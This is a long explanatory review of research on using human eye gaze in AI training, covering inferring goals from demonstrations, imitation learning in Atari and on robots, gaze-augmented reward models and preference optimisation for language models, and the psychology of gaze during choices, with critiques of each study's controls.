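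Le and colleagues' players were also fairly naive about the program. In the third condition they knew that it would use their gaze, but not how. A player who had read the paper could stare at the real goal for half a second longer than usual, and the honesty degree would fall to nearly zero. The program would then discount the goal because the player had stared at it. A designer could respond by giving long looks more weight again, but that would bring back the original program, which a player can fool by staring at a false goal.

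## Learning from the gaze of people who demonstrate a task

People who show a robot how to do something usually want it to understand their goal, but a single demonstration often fits several goals. Some researchers have used the demonstrator's gaze to choose between those goals. Others have used gaze to train a program to attend to the same parts of a picture as the person it copies.

### Working back from actions to a reward

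The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is to copy them. In behavioural cloning, a program learns which action the person took in each situation, but not what the action was for, so it may go wrong when the situation changes.

Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to recover the purpose behind a demonstration. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward, a number for how good each outcome is, and the program searches for actions that earn the most reward. The inverse version uses a person's actions to infer the reward they seem to be pursuing. A robot can then pursue the same reward in a room with a different layout.

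Suppose a person puts a cup down next to a plate and on a red mat. They may want it near the plate or on the mat. The Bayesian form of the method uses the same rule as before:

P(reward | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward) × P(reward)

The calculation of P(actions | reward) assumes that people usually, but not always, choose good options. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(c × value), where c is higher for people who choose good options more reliably.

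Suppose the table has four free spots: by the plate and on the mat, by the plate only, on the mat only, and away from both. If the person cares only about the plate, the first two spots are worth 1 and the others 0. With c = 2, they choose the first spot with probability e² / (2e² + 2), or 44%. If they care only about the mat, the first and third spots are worth 1, and the probability is again 44%. The demonstration therefore doesn't show which reward the person has, and repeating it a hundred times on the same table wouldn't help.

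Repetition can even mislead the program. A third possible reward gives 1 only to a spot that is both by the plate and on the mat, and under that reward the person chooses the first spot 71% of the time. After five identical demonstrations, the probability of this reward relative to each of the other two has grown 11-fold. But the person may care only about the plate and have repeated the placement out of habit, in which case the robot's mistake will become apparent when someone moves the mat.

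Gaze could help distinguish the rewards. Suppose that people who want a cup near the plate look mostly at the plate in 70% of placements, and people who want it on the mat look mostly at the plate in 40%. If the two rewards were equally likely beforehand, a demonstration in which the person looks mostly at the plate raises the probability of the plate reward to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.40), or about 64%.

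The 40% is included because people also look at a plate to avoid knocking it, and can see a large red mat without looking directly at it. A program that ignored this would often choose the wrong reward. The teacher could also resolve the ambiguity without an eye tracker, by moving the mat and demonstrating again. Gaze is most useful when demonstrations take a lot of time or money, or when the teacher doesn't notice that the first one was ambiguous.

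### A ladle between a plate and a bowl

In *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning*, Saran, Thomaz and colleagues (2019) asked 20 people, half of whom had worked with a robot arm before, to teach a robot while wearing eye-tracking glasses. In one task, the teacher had to place a ladle either to the left of a red plate or to the right of a yellow bowl. The plate and bowl stood side by side with a gap between them, so both instructions led to the same spot. In the other task, the teacher poured pasta from two cups into two bowls.

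Everyone taught the robot in two ways. In video demonstrations, they did the task themselves in front of the robot's camera, which took at most about 25 seconds. In kinesthetic demonstrations, they moved the robot's arm by hand and saved a series of positions, called keyframes. This took two to seven minutes.

*Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) found that the device people use to demonstrate a task affects where they look, and that this changes how well a robot learns from their gaze. When people poured pasta themselves, they looked at the object that mattered for the current step at least 70% of the time. When they moved the robot's arm instead, they kept glancing at its gripper and made 12 times as many gaze switches between objects, partly because these demonstrations lasted much longer.

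Saran and colleagues also tested whether gaze can be used to find the boundaries between steps, such as the change from grasping a cup to pouring. For each keyframe, they compared the object the teacher looked at most in the three seconds before with the object the teacher looked at most in the three seconds after. Among experienced users, the object changed at 28% of the keyframes that began a new step and at 16% of the others. Among novices, the figures were 25% and 19%. A program that relied on this change alone would miss about three quarters of the boundaries.

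Gaze helped a little more when a neural network used it with first-person video to recognise the current step. For video demonstrations, it raised one network's accuracy from 82.4% to 88.9%, but another's only from 87.0% to 87.6%. For kinesthetic demonstrations, it raised both networks' accuracy by about one percentage point.

The ladle task is the real test of gaze as evidence about reward. On average, teachers looked longer at the object in their instruction, although for experienced users moving the robot's arm the difference was not statistically reliable. The researchers put this into the prior:

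P(reward | actions, gaze) ∝ P(actions | reward) × P(reward | gaze)

A candidate reward here is a set of weights for positions around the plate and the bowl. If a reward gives more weight to the object that the teacher looked at less, it gets a penalty equal to the ratio of the two looking times. For example, if the teacher looked at the plate for 3 seconds and the bowl for 1 second, every reward that favours the bowl gets a penalty of 3.

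As printed, the formula makes P(reward | gaze) zero or negative, which is impossible for a probability, so the penalty presumably applies to its logarithm. In that case, rewards that favour the bowl become e⁻³, or about 0.05, times as probable as before. Even if the teacher looked at the plate for only 1.1 seconds and the bowl for 1 second, the factor would be 0.33. Small differences in looking time, which may be due to chance, can therefore change the prior a lot.

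The researchers then moved the plate and bowl to 100 different arrangements in a simulation. They measured how much reward the robot lost compared with the best placement, after learning from five ambiguous demonstrations:

| Demonstration and instruction | Loss without gaze | Loss with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Video, next to the bowl | 0.678 | 0.046 |
| Video, next to the plate | 0.036 | 0.021 |
| Kinesthetic, next to the bowl | 0.619 | 0.329 |
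| Kinesthetic, next to the plate | 0.081 | 0.032 |

The published averages are a 67% reduction for video and 54% for kinesthetic teaching, but the individual rows are more informative. Without gaze, the program had to guess, and in these runs it happened to favour the plate. Gaze made little absolute difference where that guess was right and a large difference where it was wrong.

This is good evidence that gaze can help distinguish between rewards that are consistent with the same action. But only two objects were serious candidates, and the teachers had just heard one of them named. Someone deciding for themselves where to put a ladle might divide their gaze more evenly.

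### Copying a player's attention in Atari games

Other researchers have used gaze to help programs copy people better, without trying to infer a reward. For *AGIL*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) recorded three people playing eight Atari games. In one, the player steers a submarine among identical enemies. If the player moves left, a copying program can't identify which enemy prompted the move, but the player's gaze can show it.

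AGIL trains one network to predict where players look. A second network then chooses actions from two versions of each game image, the original and one that keeps only the parts a player would probably look at. Its game scores were 3% to 1,144% higher than those from imitation learning without gaze.

Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, found a simpler method that worked better. During training, they penalized the network for failing to respond to the places where a player would look. They didn't penalize it for attending elsewhere, because players can use things they remember or see from the corner of an eye. With 15 minutes of play per game, scores rose by an average of 95% over 20 games. The average gain falls to 42% without *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the score rose from 100 points to 1,200.

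They also added the penalty to a form of inverse reinforcement learning that infers a reward from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. The average gain was 390%, again inflated by an outlier. In *Frostbite*, the score rose from 1 point to 37, a gain of over 3,500%, but ordinary copying scored more than 1,600 points.

Two of their controls are more useful today. Because AGIL has a larger network than ordinary copying, they retrained it without gaze, using the original picture in both inputs. With 300 minutes of play, this version gained 28% and the real AGIL gained 52%, so more than half of the benefit did not depend on gaze. They also replaced the gaze maps with maps of what was moving on the screen. In a version of copying that has to work out the player's actions from the pictures, the motion maps gave a gain of 134%, compared with 161% for gaze.

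The large gains have not held up well. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) retested the older methods on new recordings of 15 games. AGIL improved on ordinary copying by 3.5% on average, and the 2020 penalty improved on it by 1.4%. Part of the earlier gains may reflect a weak starting point, since ordinary copying had done poorly on an older public dataset, while the new recordings came from strong players.

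Banayeeanzade and colleagues' own method gained 13%, and 27% when they added a misleading clue to the screen. It addresses a problem called causal confusion. Suppose a program learns to drive from a camera inside a car, where a light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The program may learn to brake when the dashboard light is on. As with the cup on the mat, two explanations fit the same action. The driver's gaze helps identify the right one, because drivers look at the traffic light. The researchers acknowledge that even experts can be distracted by irrelevant things, and a program would learn those looks too.

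### Robots trained on an operator's gaze

*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, October 2026) reported a much larger test on a real robot. Twenty people gave 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks by controlling the robot remotely, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked on a screen showing its camera feed. The researchers used these demonstrations to train a vision-language-action model, which turns camera pictures and a written instruction into movements. An extra term in the training directed the model's attention towards where the operator had looked. Once trained, the robot doesn't need an eye tracker.

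Over 18 tasks, with 100 attempts at each, the success rate rose from 48.1% to 58.6%, and every task improved. On six of the tasks, the researchers also pulled the model's attention towards other places:

| Target for the model's attention | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| The whole picture evenly | 49.5% |
| The centre of the picture | 55.5% |
| Predicted gaze | 67.2% |
| Recorded gaze | 73.5% |

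The first three rows show that the choice of attention target matters. But gaze predicted from the pictures by a general-purpose model gave more than half of the 14-point gain. Using recorded gaze instead added about six points. The gain also depended on keeping the extra term weak. Making it ten times stronger reduced success to 58.0%, slightly worse than without gaze.

*Gaze2Act* (2026) describes a robot that uses gaze both during training and while it works. As the robot works, users show it which object to handle by looking at that object, much as people look at something before reaching for it. GazeAct's operators only taught the robot which parts of a scene matter for a task.

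### The same accuracy with the wrong gaze

*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (Sarch, Campbell and colleagues, November 2026) included a stricter control. The researchers recorded 58 people as they answered questions about charts, counted objects and searched crowded pictures. The aim was to train a vision-language model, which answers written questions about pictures, to reason more like people.

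A large model received each picture and question with a list of the places where a person had looked. It wrote reasoning in which each step pointed to a location in the picture. The researchers discarded reasoning that led to a wrong answer and trained a smaller model on the rest. In the version called Gaze-All, the large model had to write a step for every fixation. For the control, the researchers shuffled the lists across examples, so the large model had to explain fixations from someone looking at a different picture.

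They measured accuracy on six sets of test questions and how well the locations in the smaller model's reasoning matched where people looked. They expressed this match in bits per fixation. At 1 bit, the model's locations predict human fixations twice as well as an even spread over the picture, and at 0 bits they do no better. For comparison, half of a person's fixations predict the other half at 1.97 bits.

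| Training | Accuracy | Match with human gaze |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 55.5% | 0.46 bits |
| Gaze-All | 55.9% | 1.04 bits |
| Gaze-All, shuffled | 55.8% | 0.01 bits |
| Reasoning written without gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 bits |
| Gaze as a hint | 65.3% | 0.84 bits |
| Gaze as a hint, shuffled | 63.4% | 0.68 bits |

Shuffling the records destroyed the match with human gaze, so the model trained on the right records had learned something about where people look. But this model, Gaze-All, was hardly more accurate overall than the original model and far less accurate than reasoning written without gaze. Having to explain every fixation often made the model repeatedly recheck what it had already seen.

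The results for individual tests show most clearly why the control is needed. On one set of questions about high-resolution pictures, Gaze-All raised accuracy from 44.7% to 50.8%, but accuracy was 51.5% with shuffled gaze. Without the control, a researcher would have credited the six-point gain to human gaze. The gain must have come from something else in the training, perhaps from practice at writing out reasoning that leads to a correct answer.

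Gaze did improve accuracy slightly in the most accurate version, where the large model received the fixations only as a hint. It could ignore some, add locations of its own, and rely on the picture if the two disagreed. Accuracy was 65.3%, about one point higher than without gaze, and shuffling the gaze records lowered it to 63.4%. Sarch and colleagues don't explain how they shuffled the records in this version. If they shuffled them as before, accuracy was about two points higher with the right gaze than with the wrong gaze, and the wrong gaze was slightly worse than none.

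Even that small advantage disappeared after reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers on more than 100,000 new questions and used no gaze. The models trained with and without gaze hints then both scored 68.8%. The gaze-trained model still matched human gaze better (1.15 bits against 0.99), and a location in its reasoning was on or near the right object 84% of the time, compared with 80% for the other model. More accurate locations could help people check an answer. But the researchers didn't put a shuffled version through the same training, so it is unclear how much of this difference depends on having the right gaze.

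### Choosing what to shuffle

Adding gaze to a program's training usually changes other things as well. AGIL also got a larger network, and Gaze-All got a new style of reasoning to imitate, so comparing a program with and without gaze measures the combined effect of these changes. Shuffling the gaze data across examples keeps its amount and format the same and breaks only its link to each example. None of the Atari and robot studies above reports this test, which is just as necessary when researchers add gaze features to the reward models of language models.

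Shuffling gaze records across all examples is a fairly easy test to pass if the pictures differ. Fixations from another picture often land on nothing relevant, so the correct records may give better results only because they mark where the objects are. A harder test for GazeAct would swap gaze records between operators at the same stage of the same task. If success stayed at 73.5%, the robot would be learning where people generally look during that task and nothing from the individual operator's gaze.

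To show that gaze reveals a goal, researchers have to swap gaze records between people who see the same scene but want different things. The ladle recordings are well suited to this test. If the program received the looking times of teachers given the other instruction, it should choose the wrong object and lose more reward overall than it does without gaze data.

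## Adding predicted gaze to the reward models of language models

In the GazeAct study, gaze that a model predicted from the pictures gave the robot more than half the benefit of recorded gaze. Predicted gaze is easier to obtain because nobody has to sit in front of an eye tracker. Several groups have used it to help train language models, where the aim is to learn which of two answers people prefer.

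### From choices to scores

A reward model learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. It gives each answer a reward, and a standard formula turns the two rewards into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = e^(reward of A) / (e^(reward of A) + e^(reward of B))

If answer A gets a reward of 2 and answer B gets 1, the predicted probability that people prefer A is 73%. If they chose B, training adjusts the model to lower A's reward and raise B's. After training on thousands of such choices, the model can score answers that nobody has judged. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write answers with high rewards. To test a reward model, researchers measure how often it gives the preferred answer the higher reward in pairs it was not trained on, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

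### How GazeReward works

Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, proposed giving the reward model information about how people would read each answer. Their system, GazeReward, uses up to five measures for each word:

- **First fixation duration:** how long the first fixation on the word lasts.
- **Total reading time:** how long all fixations on the word last together.
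- **Number of fixations** on the word.
- **Go-past time:** the time from first fixating the word until the eyes move past it to the right, including any looks back at earlier words.
- **Fixation proportion:** the share of readers who look at the word at all.

Suppose a reader looks at "cucumber" for 220 milliseconds, goes back to an earlier word for 180, returns to "cucumber" for 150 and then reads on. The word's first fixation duration is 220 milliseconds, its total reading time is 370, its number of fixations is two and its go-past time is 550.

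Nobody's eyes were tracked for GazeReward itself. It works as follows:

1. Feed the prompt and one answer to a gaze predictor, a small language model trained on recordings of people reading English. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tried two designs from other research groups. One came already trained and predicts only total reading time. They trained the other themselves, and it predicts all five measures.
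2. Match the predictions to the reward model's tokens, the words and pieces of words it processes. If the predictor splits a word into two pieces and the reward model splits it into three, add up the reading time and divide it equally among the three.
3. Use a small neural network to turn the measures for each token into a list of numbers as long as the list that represents the token's text.
4. Either put the gaze lists in front of the text lists, or add each gaze list to the text list for the same token.
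5. Train the reward model on the combined input in the usual way. The gaze predictor itself does not change.

The researchers tested this on two collections of human judgements. In OASST1, volunteers ranked answers written for an open-source assistant, and the researchers used the two most different answers to each prompt. In HelpSteer2, several annotators rated each answer, and the answer rated more helpful counted as preferred. Each collection provided about 6,000 training pairs. The reward models started from Llama 3 8B, from a version of it already trained to follow instructions, or from Mistral 7B.

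The table gives the average accuracy over three training runs, with the best of the gaze versions for each model:

| Accuracy (%) | OASST1, text only | OASST1, with gaze | HelpSteer2, text only | HelpSteer2, with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9 ± 0.5 | 70.2 ± 0.1 | 54.7 ± 0.7 | 62.3 ± 0.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5 ± 2.1 | 71.5 ± 0.5 | 53.3 ± 0.8 | 62.4 ± 1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3 ± 0.1 | 71.0 ± 1.0 | 54.1 ± 0.3 | 58.7 ± 2.4 |

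The gains are between four and nine percentage points; the paper's "over 10%" is relative to the text-only score. Picking the best version after seeing the test results inflates these gains somewhat, but all 30 combinations of model, data and gaze features did better than text alone, the weakest by 1.3 points.

Those 30 comparisons share only six text-only baselines, so a baseline that happened to be low would make several gaze versions look good at once. The test sets are also small. OASST1 has 416 test pairs, so an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about two points from the choice of pairs alone. The ± figures in the table don't include this error.

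The text-only models were weak. On HelpSteer2 they were barely better than guessing. On RewardBench, a separate set of 2,985 test items, the text-only Mistral model was right 41.2% of the time, and adding predicted gaze raised this to 60.5%. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues describe this as a gain of more than 40%, but reversing every answer of the text-only model would have given 58.8%. A baseline this far below chance shows that something went wrong in training or that the model learned a rule that doesn't carry over to RewardBench, so almost any change might have helped. The researchers attribute the low baselines to small models and little data.

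### Dividing a reward among words

A more accurate reward model is useful only if it leads to better answers or cheaper training. Galliamov, Titov and Pershin tested this in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling* (July 2025). They trained language models with a GazeReward-style reward model, and also with an ordinary reward model whose reward they divided among the words of the answer according to predicted gaze.

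Normally, the language model gets one reward for a whole answer, which doesn't show which words earned it. Galliamov and colleagues gave token i, with predicted total reading time tᵢ, this share of the reward R:

rᵢ = R × e^(tᵢ) / (e^(t₁) + e^(t₂) + … + e^(tₙ))

If an answer has three tokens with reading times of 1, 2 and 3 in the predictor's units, they get 9%, 24% and 67% of the reward.

The researchers compared the three methods on two language models, with three runs each. A different reward model, not used in any of the training, scored the results. The table shows the improvement in that score and how many training steps it took for the score to level off:

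| Method | Llama: score | Llama: steps | Mistral: score | Mistral: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 41.4 ± 0.2 | 1.21 ± 0.15 | 53.4 ± 0.3 |
| GazeReward-style model | 1.19 ± 0.10 | 28.3 ± 0.5 | 1.10 ± 0.31 | 29.2 ± 1.0 |
| Reward divided by gaze | 1.22 ± 0.12 | 22.3 ± 1.0 | 1.16 ± 0.25 | 30.6 ± 0.7 |

Training was 1.5 to 1.9 times faster with predicted gaze, and the differences in training steps are far larger than the uncertainty. With another training algorithm, it was about 1.3 times faster. Another reward model's scores for the final answers don't differ reliably, so gaze saved computing time without measurably improving the answers.

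The speed-up from dividing the reward may have little to do with where people look. Galliamov and colleagues mention an earlier method that also sped up training by dividing the reward according to the reward model's own internal attention. They didn't compare their method with that one, or with giving every word an equal share.

They may even have used something close to an equal share. They report average gaze scores for different kinds of word, ranging between 0.01 for "to" and 0.27 for verbs. If the formula uses numbers on that scale, a verb gets only about 1.3 times as much reward as "to". The benefit would then come mostly from giving the model feedback throughout the answer. But such feedback can't explain why the GazeReward-style model was also faster, since that model still gave one reward per answer.

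### Mostly recorded gaze in direct preference optimisation

Developers can also skip the reward model by using direct preference optimisation. They train the language model on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the other. *The Pupil Becomes the Master* (Kiegeland et al., 2024) had already combined this method with eye-tracking data to control whether a model's text sounds positive or negative.

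Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025), in *AlEYEgnment*, used gaze data to teach a Mistral model to recognise grammatical sentences. Most of the data were recorded rather than predicted. The recordings came from 38 people, who each read one sentence from each of 153 pairs. Each pair had a grammatical and an ungrammatical version of a sentence. People tend to pause longer and look back more often when they reach a grammatical error, and they do so more for bad errors than for mild ones.

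The researchers added a penalty to the training:

penalty = similarity of the model's internal representations of the two sentences × distance between the gaze records

If people's eyes moved very differently over the two sentences, the penalty pushes the model harder to represent them differently. The distance between the eye movements has no direction, so it doesn't show which sentence is grammatical. The labels show that, and gaze only changes how hard the penalty pushes. After training, the model works without gaze data.

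They tested the model on sentences that resembled the training sentences and on others that didn't:

| Accuracy (%) | Similar sentences | Different sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.6 | 72.9 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 72.6 ± 0.2 | 67.2 ± 0.4 |
| With a penalty that ignores gaze | 76.2 ± 0.5 | 73.7 ± 0.7 |
| With a penalty based on recorded gaze | 80.2 ± 0.7 | 79.3 ± 0.9 |

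The penalty without gaze produced about half of the improvement over ordinary preference optimisation. Adding recorded gaze gained another four to six points, much more than the results varied between the three runs. This is better evidence that gaze helps than GazeReward provides, because Bondar and colleagues removed the gaze and kept the rest of the method. However, removing the gaze also changes the penalty's average strength. Swapping the gaze distances between sentence pairs would avoid this.

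Adding 30 sentence pairs with predicted scanpaths barely changed accuracy, which stayed at 76.2% on similar sentences and rose from 73.1% to 73.5% on different ones. This was a weak test, because there were few new pairs and the predictor supplied no fixation durations. Judging grammar is also a much narrower task than choosing the better of two answers.

### Spreading reading time over neighbouring words

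People take in more than the word they are looking at. In English, the useful region extends about 3 to 4 letters to the left of the fixated point and 14 to 15 to the right. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, built this into GazeReward. They spread each token's predicted total reading time over its neighbours, with less for tokens further away:

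weight = e^(−distance² / (2 × width²))

The reward model learns separate widths for the left and right during training. With typical learned widths of 0.8 on the left and 3.5 on the right, a token one place to the left gets 46% as much weight as the fixated token. On the right, the weight doesn't fall that low until the fifth token. Rescaling the weights then keeps the total reading time the same.

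Lee and colleagues trained every version six times. The ± figures are standard deviations between runs:

| Data and model | GazeReward (%) | With spreading (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OASST1, Llama 3 8B Instruct, gaze in front of text | 68.4 ± 3.9 | 74.7 ± 1.6 |
| OASST1, Llama 3 8B, gaze in front of text | 69.2 ± 4.9 | 74.8 ± 1.3 |
| OASST1, Llama 3 8B Instruct, gaze added to text | 70.3 ± 1.3 | 71.9 ± 1.2 |
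| OASST1, Llama 3 8B, gaze added to text | 69.3 ± 0.8 | 71.2 ± 1.2 |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3 8B, gaze in front of text | 59.5 ± 3.7 | 62.6 ± 1.7 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 3 8B, gaze in front of text | 65.7 ± 2.1 | 74.2 ± 0.5 |

Spreading helped in every row, though the gain on HelpSteer2 could be due to chance. The baseline is GazeReward, not a text-only model, so these figures don't measure what gaze contributes.

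The new results provide a useful check on the original study. The averages for GazeReward are close to those Lopez-Cardona and colleagues reported. The variation between runs is also similar when gaze is added to the text, but much larger when gaze is put in front of it. For Llama 3 8B on OASST1, the original figure with gaze in front was 69.3 ± 0.6 and the new one is 69.2 ± 4.9. If single runs vary by almost five points, three runs of each version are too few to establish a gain of four points.

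It is also doubtful that spreading works because it imitates human vision. A version that spread reading time equally to both sides scored 74.2 ± 1.9, about the same as the lopsided version's 74.8. A fixed spread with roughly human proportions scored only 71.5 ± 2.3. On HelpSteer2, the learned spread was wider on the left, the opposite of how people read English. Lee and colleagues suggest that spreading smooths out errors in the predictions, so that one badly predicted token matters less. That explanation seems sufficient, and it would apply to any noisy feature.

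The largest gain came on UltraFeedback, where the ratings come from an AI model. No human judged those answers, so the gain can't come from modeling the judge's eye movements more realistically.

### Nothing new about the person who chose

Suppose Ana and Ben read the same two answers, and Ana prefers the short one while Ben prefers the detailed one. Their real eye movements might differ, but GazeReward's gaze features are the same for both because the predictor receives only the text. The predictor has no information about who is reading, what they wanted to know or which part changed their mind.

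The objection goes further than individual differences. Predicted gaze is computed entirely from text that the reward model already has, so

P(choice | text, predicted gaze) = P(choice | text)

This holds for average preferences as well as for Ana's. A reward model that already made the best possible use of the text would gain nothing from the extra features. These features contain no feedback from the people whose choices the model is learning to predict, although Lopez-Cardona and colleagues call them "(artificial) implicit feedback". Gaze recorded from those people can add such information. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) raised accuracy from 55% to 64% by using gaze and mouse movements from the people who made the choices.

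### How a redundant feature can still help

Real reward models are far from ideal, and a feature that contains no new information can make a rule easier to learn. Suppose a program has to learn from a few examples which rooms cost more to carpet. If it already has the length and width of each room, the area adds no information. But the program can learn the rule from fewer examples if it is given the area, because it doesn't have to learn to multiply length by width first.

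Predicted gaze might work in the same way. The predictor is trained on gaze from dozens of readers who never saw the preference data, so it adds general knowledge of which words people linger on, skip or reread. A reward model trained on only 6,000 pairs might not learn this by itself. Bondar and colleagues' results give this idea some support. When they averaged the recorded gaze of all readers, accuracy fell by about one point or less, so most of what helped was common to the readers, and a good enough predictor could in principle supply it.

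If this is right, predicted gaze should help most when there are few examples and stop helping when there are many. Deng, Prasse and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-Trained Language Models Augmented with Synthetic Scanpaths for Natural Language Understanding*, found exactly that on eight language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They predicted a scanpath for each text and gave the word representations from BERT, an older language model, to a second network in the order of the predicted fixations:

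| Training examples per task | Average score, BERT alone | Average score, with predicted scanpaths |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60.5 | 62.8 |
| 500 | 67.2 | 68.6 |
| 1,000 | 70.5 | 71.8 |
| All (2,500 to 392,000) | 78.5 | 78.5 |

However, another result in the same paper casts doubt on whether knowledge of human reading was responsible. Deng and colleagues tested BERT on a small set of sentences labelled as positive or negative, the kind of dataset where gaze is supposed to help most. Adding predicted scanpaths raised its F1 score from 82.9 to 85.4. Nearly all of that gain remained, with a score of 85.0, when they used a scanpath generator that had never been trained on eye movements and learned only from the sentence labels. The standard errors were about two points, so the difference between the two versions is too small to distinguish them.

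### Tests that would settle it

None of the three studies of predicted gaze in reward models or reinforcement learning included a comparison of this kind. Several would be easy to run:

| Change to the method | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Replace the gaze features with random numbers | Whether extra input helps by itself, for instance by making the model less likely to memorise its training pairs |
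| Shuffle the gaze features among the words of an answer | Whether reading times have to belong to the right words |
| Use word length, word frequency and answer length instead | Whether predicted gaze is better than simple properties of the text |
| Train the same predictor on something other than gaze | Whether the benefit comes from adding a second language model |
| Repeat with 1,000, 6,000 and 60,000 preference pairs | Whether the gain disappears as data grow |
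| Divide the reward equally among words | Whether Galliamov and colleagues' speed-up depends on gaze |

Shuffling is the most urgent of these tests, because accuracy stayed almost unchanged when Sarch and colleagues shuffled the recorded gaze in their Gaze-All version. The test with simple text properties matters because people look longer at long and rare words, so a gaze predictor may mostly be measuring word length and rarity. Answer length is a particular worry because longer answers often get higher scores, as Chang and colleagues point out, and the sum of predicted reading times over a whole answer is a good estimate of its length.

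The test with more data would not be enough to show why predicted gaze helps. If the gain disappeared with 60,000 pairs, that would fit the idea that gaze adds knowledge of how people read. But it would also fit the idea that gaze only acts like random numbers that prevent memorisation, since those would also help less as the data grow. Researchers would need to compare gaze, shuffled gaze and text alone at each data size, with at least six runs of each, given how much Lee and colleagues' results varied. If real predictions beat shuffled ones only when data are scarce, that would be strong evidence that gaze adds knowledge of how people read.

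In *Improving Vision-LLMs with Human Cognitive Signals*, Lopez Cardona, Abadal and Arapakis, who developed GazeReward, plan to record people's gaze while they judge the outputs of vision-language models, and to compare training on this gaze with training on synthetic gaze. If recorded gaze works better, it could be because it contains information about the person judging, or just because the model that predicts the synthetic gaze is inaccurate. Giving the vision-language model another judge's recorded gaze on the same outputs would help to separate these explanations.

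## Recording the gaze of people who judge AI outputs

Unlike predicted gaze, recorded gaze can contain information about the person making a judgement. Researchers have recorded where people looked as they chose between AI-made pictures and as they compared answers from language models. In both cases, the recordings predict people's choices better than chance. But with pictures, most of the signal appears about a second before the person presses a key, when they may already have decided.

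### Choosing between two AI-made pictures

In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people a written prompt next to two pictures that AI systems had made from it. Each person judged 60 pairs, making 1,800 choices in total. They pressed an arrow key for the picture they preferred, with no time limit or set criteria, and then rated their confidence as low, medium or high. A choice took 11 seconds on average.

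The researchers reduced each recording to 23 features, such as how long the person looked at each picture, how often their eyes moved between the two, and which picture they looked at first and last. A simple classifier then predicted the person's choice, and a second one predicted whether the person was highly confident. The researchers tested both classifiers on people whose recordings were not used to train them.

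| What the classifier used | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| **Choice:** all features | 75.1 |
| **Choice:** only the last look | 76 |
| **Choice:** everything except the last look | 67.6 |
| **Choice:** guessing | 50 |
| **Confidence:** number of switches between the pictures | 66.1 |
| **Confidence:** all features | 62.4 |
| **Confidence:** time taken to choose | 58.1 |
| **Confidence:** always answering "not highly confident" | 55.0 |

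The picture a person looked at last was the best predictor of their choice, and the other features added nothing to that prediction. The picture they looked at first did not help predict the choice. People divided their gaze almost evenly between the pictures until about a second before the key press. By the time they pressed the key, about 80% of them were looking at the picture they chose.

Papadopoulos and colleagues take the 67.6% as a sign that people look more at the chosen picture throughout the trial. But they removed only the location of the last look, and the total looking times still included the final second. Over the whole trial, people looked at the chosen picture for 2.30 seconds and at the other for 2.13, a difference of 0.17 seconds. If they spent 60% of the final second looking at the pictures, and 65% of that time on the chosen one, that second alone would produce a difference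 of 0.18 seconds. The earlier looks may therefore contain almost no information about the choice. The researchers could test this by cutting the last two seconds from every recording and retraining the classifier.

The confidence result is more interesting because it doesn't depend on the final look. Unsure people switched between the pictures 0.38 times a second and highly confident people 0.31 times, so the extra switching wasn't just a result of taking longer. The researchers suggest giving less weight to judgements that look unsure when training a reward model. They consider it premature to learn preferences from gaze alone, because the signal comes so late that it is little better than waiting for the answer.

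Asking people how confident they are takes only one more key press, though. Gaze would be worth recording if it detected unreliable judgements better than people's own ratings do, but this study used those ratings as the correct answers, so it can't test this. A better test would show people the same pair again a week later and see whether gaze or the rating better predicts who changes their mind.

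### The drift towards the chosen option

Shinsuke Shimojo and colleagues described the late shift of gaze in 2003, after asking people to choose the more attractive of two faces. According to *The effect of gaze-contingent stimulus elimination on preference judgments*, people in that study looked more and more at the face they were about to pick, starting about 0.6 seconds before the choice. Shimojo's group didn't find this when people had to pick the less attractive face or the rounder one. They called the effect the gaze cascade and explained it as a feedback loop: people look more at what they like, and looking at it makes them like it more.

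Later experiments weakened the connection with liking. *The effect of order of dwells on the first dwell gaze bias* cites studies that found the same drift when people made judgements unrelated to preference, and even when they had to choose the item they did not want. *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* tested this directly by asking people to choose what they liked in one condition and what they disliked in another. In such tasks, people look more at the better option when choosing and more at the worse option when rejecting.

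Gaze therefore seems to drift towards whichever option answers the question. A program trained on the gaze of people choosing the better of two pictures would probably get someone's preference backwards if they were choosing the worse one.

Even when the question stays the same, people don't always choose what they like most. *The Tell-Tale Look* points out that this often happens when people buy things. A shopper might love one coat but, just before choosing, look last at the one they can afford.

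### How looking could tilt a choice

The attentional drift-diffusion model, which Ian Krajbich and colleagues introduced in 2010, describes how looking at something could make a person more likely to choose it. In their experiment, people rated 70 snacks from −10 to 10 and then chose between pairs of them. They more often chose the snack they had looked at longer, even when they had rated both the same, according to *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice*.

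The model keeps a running total, x, which starts at zero. The person chooses the left snack if x reaches +1 and the right snack if it reaches −1. Every millisecond, x changes by an amount that depends on where the person is looking:

Looking left: change in x = d × (left rating − θ × right rating) + noise

Looking right: change in x = d × (θ × left rating − right rating) + noise

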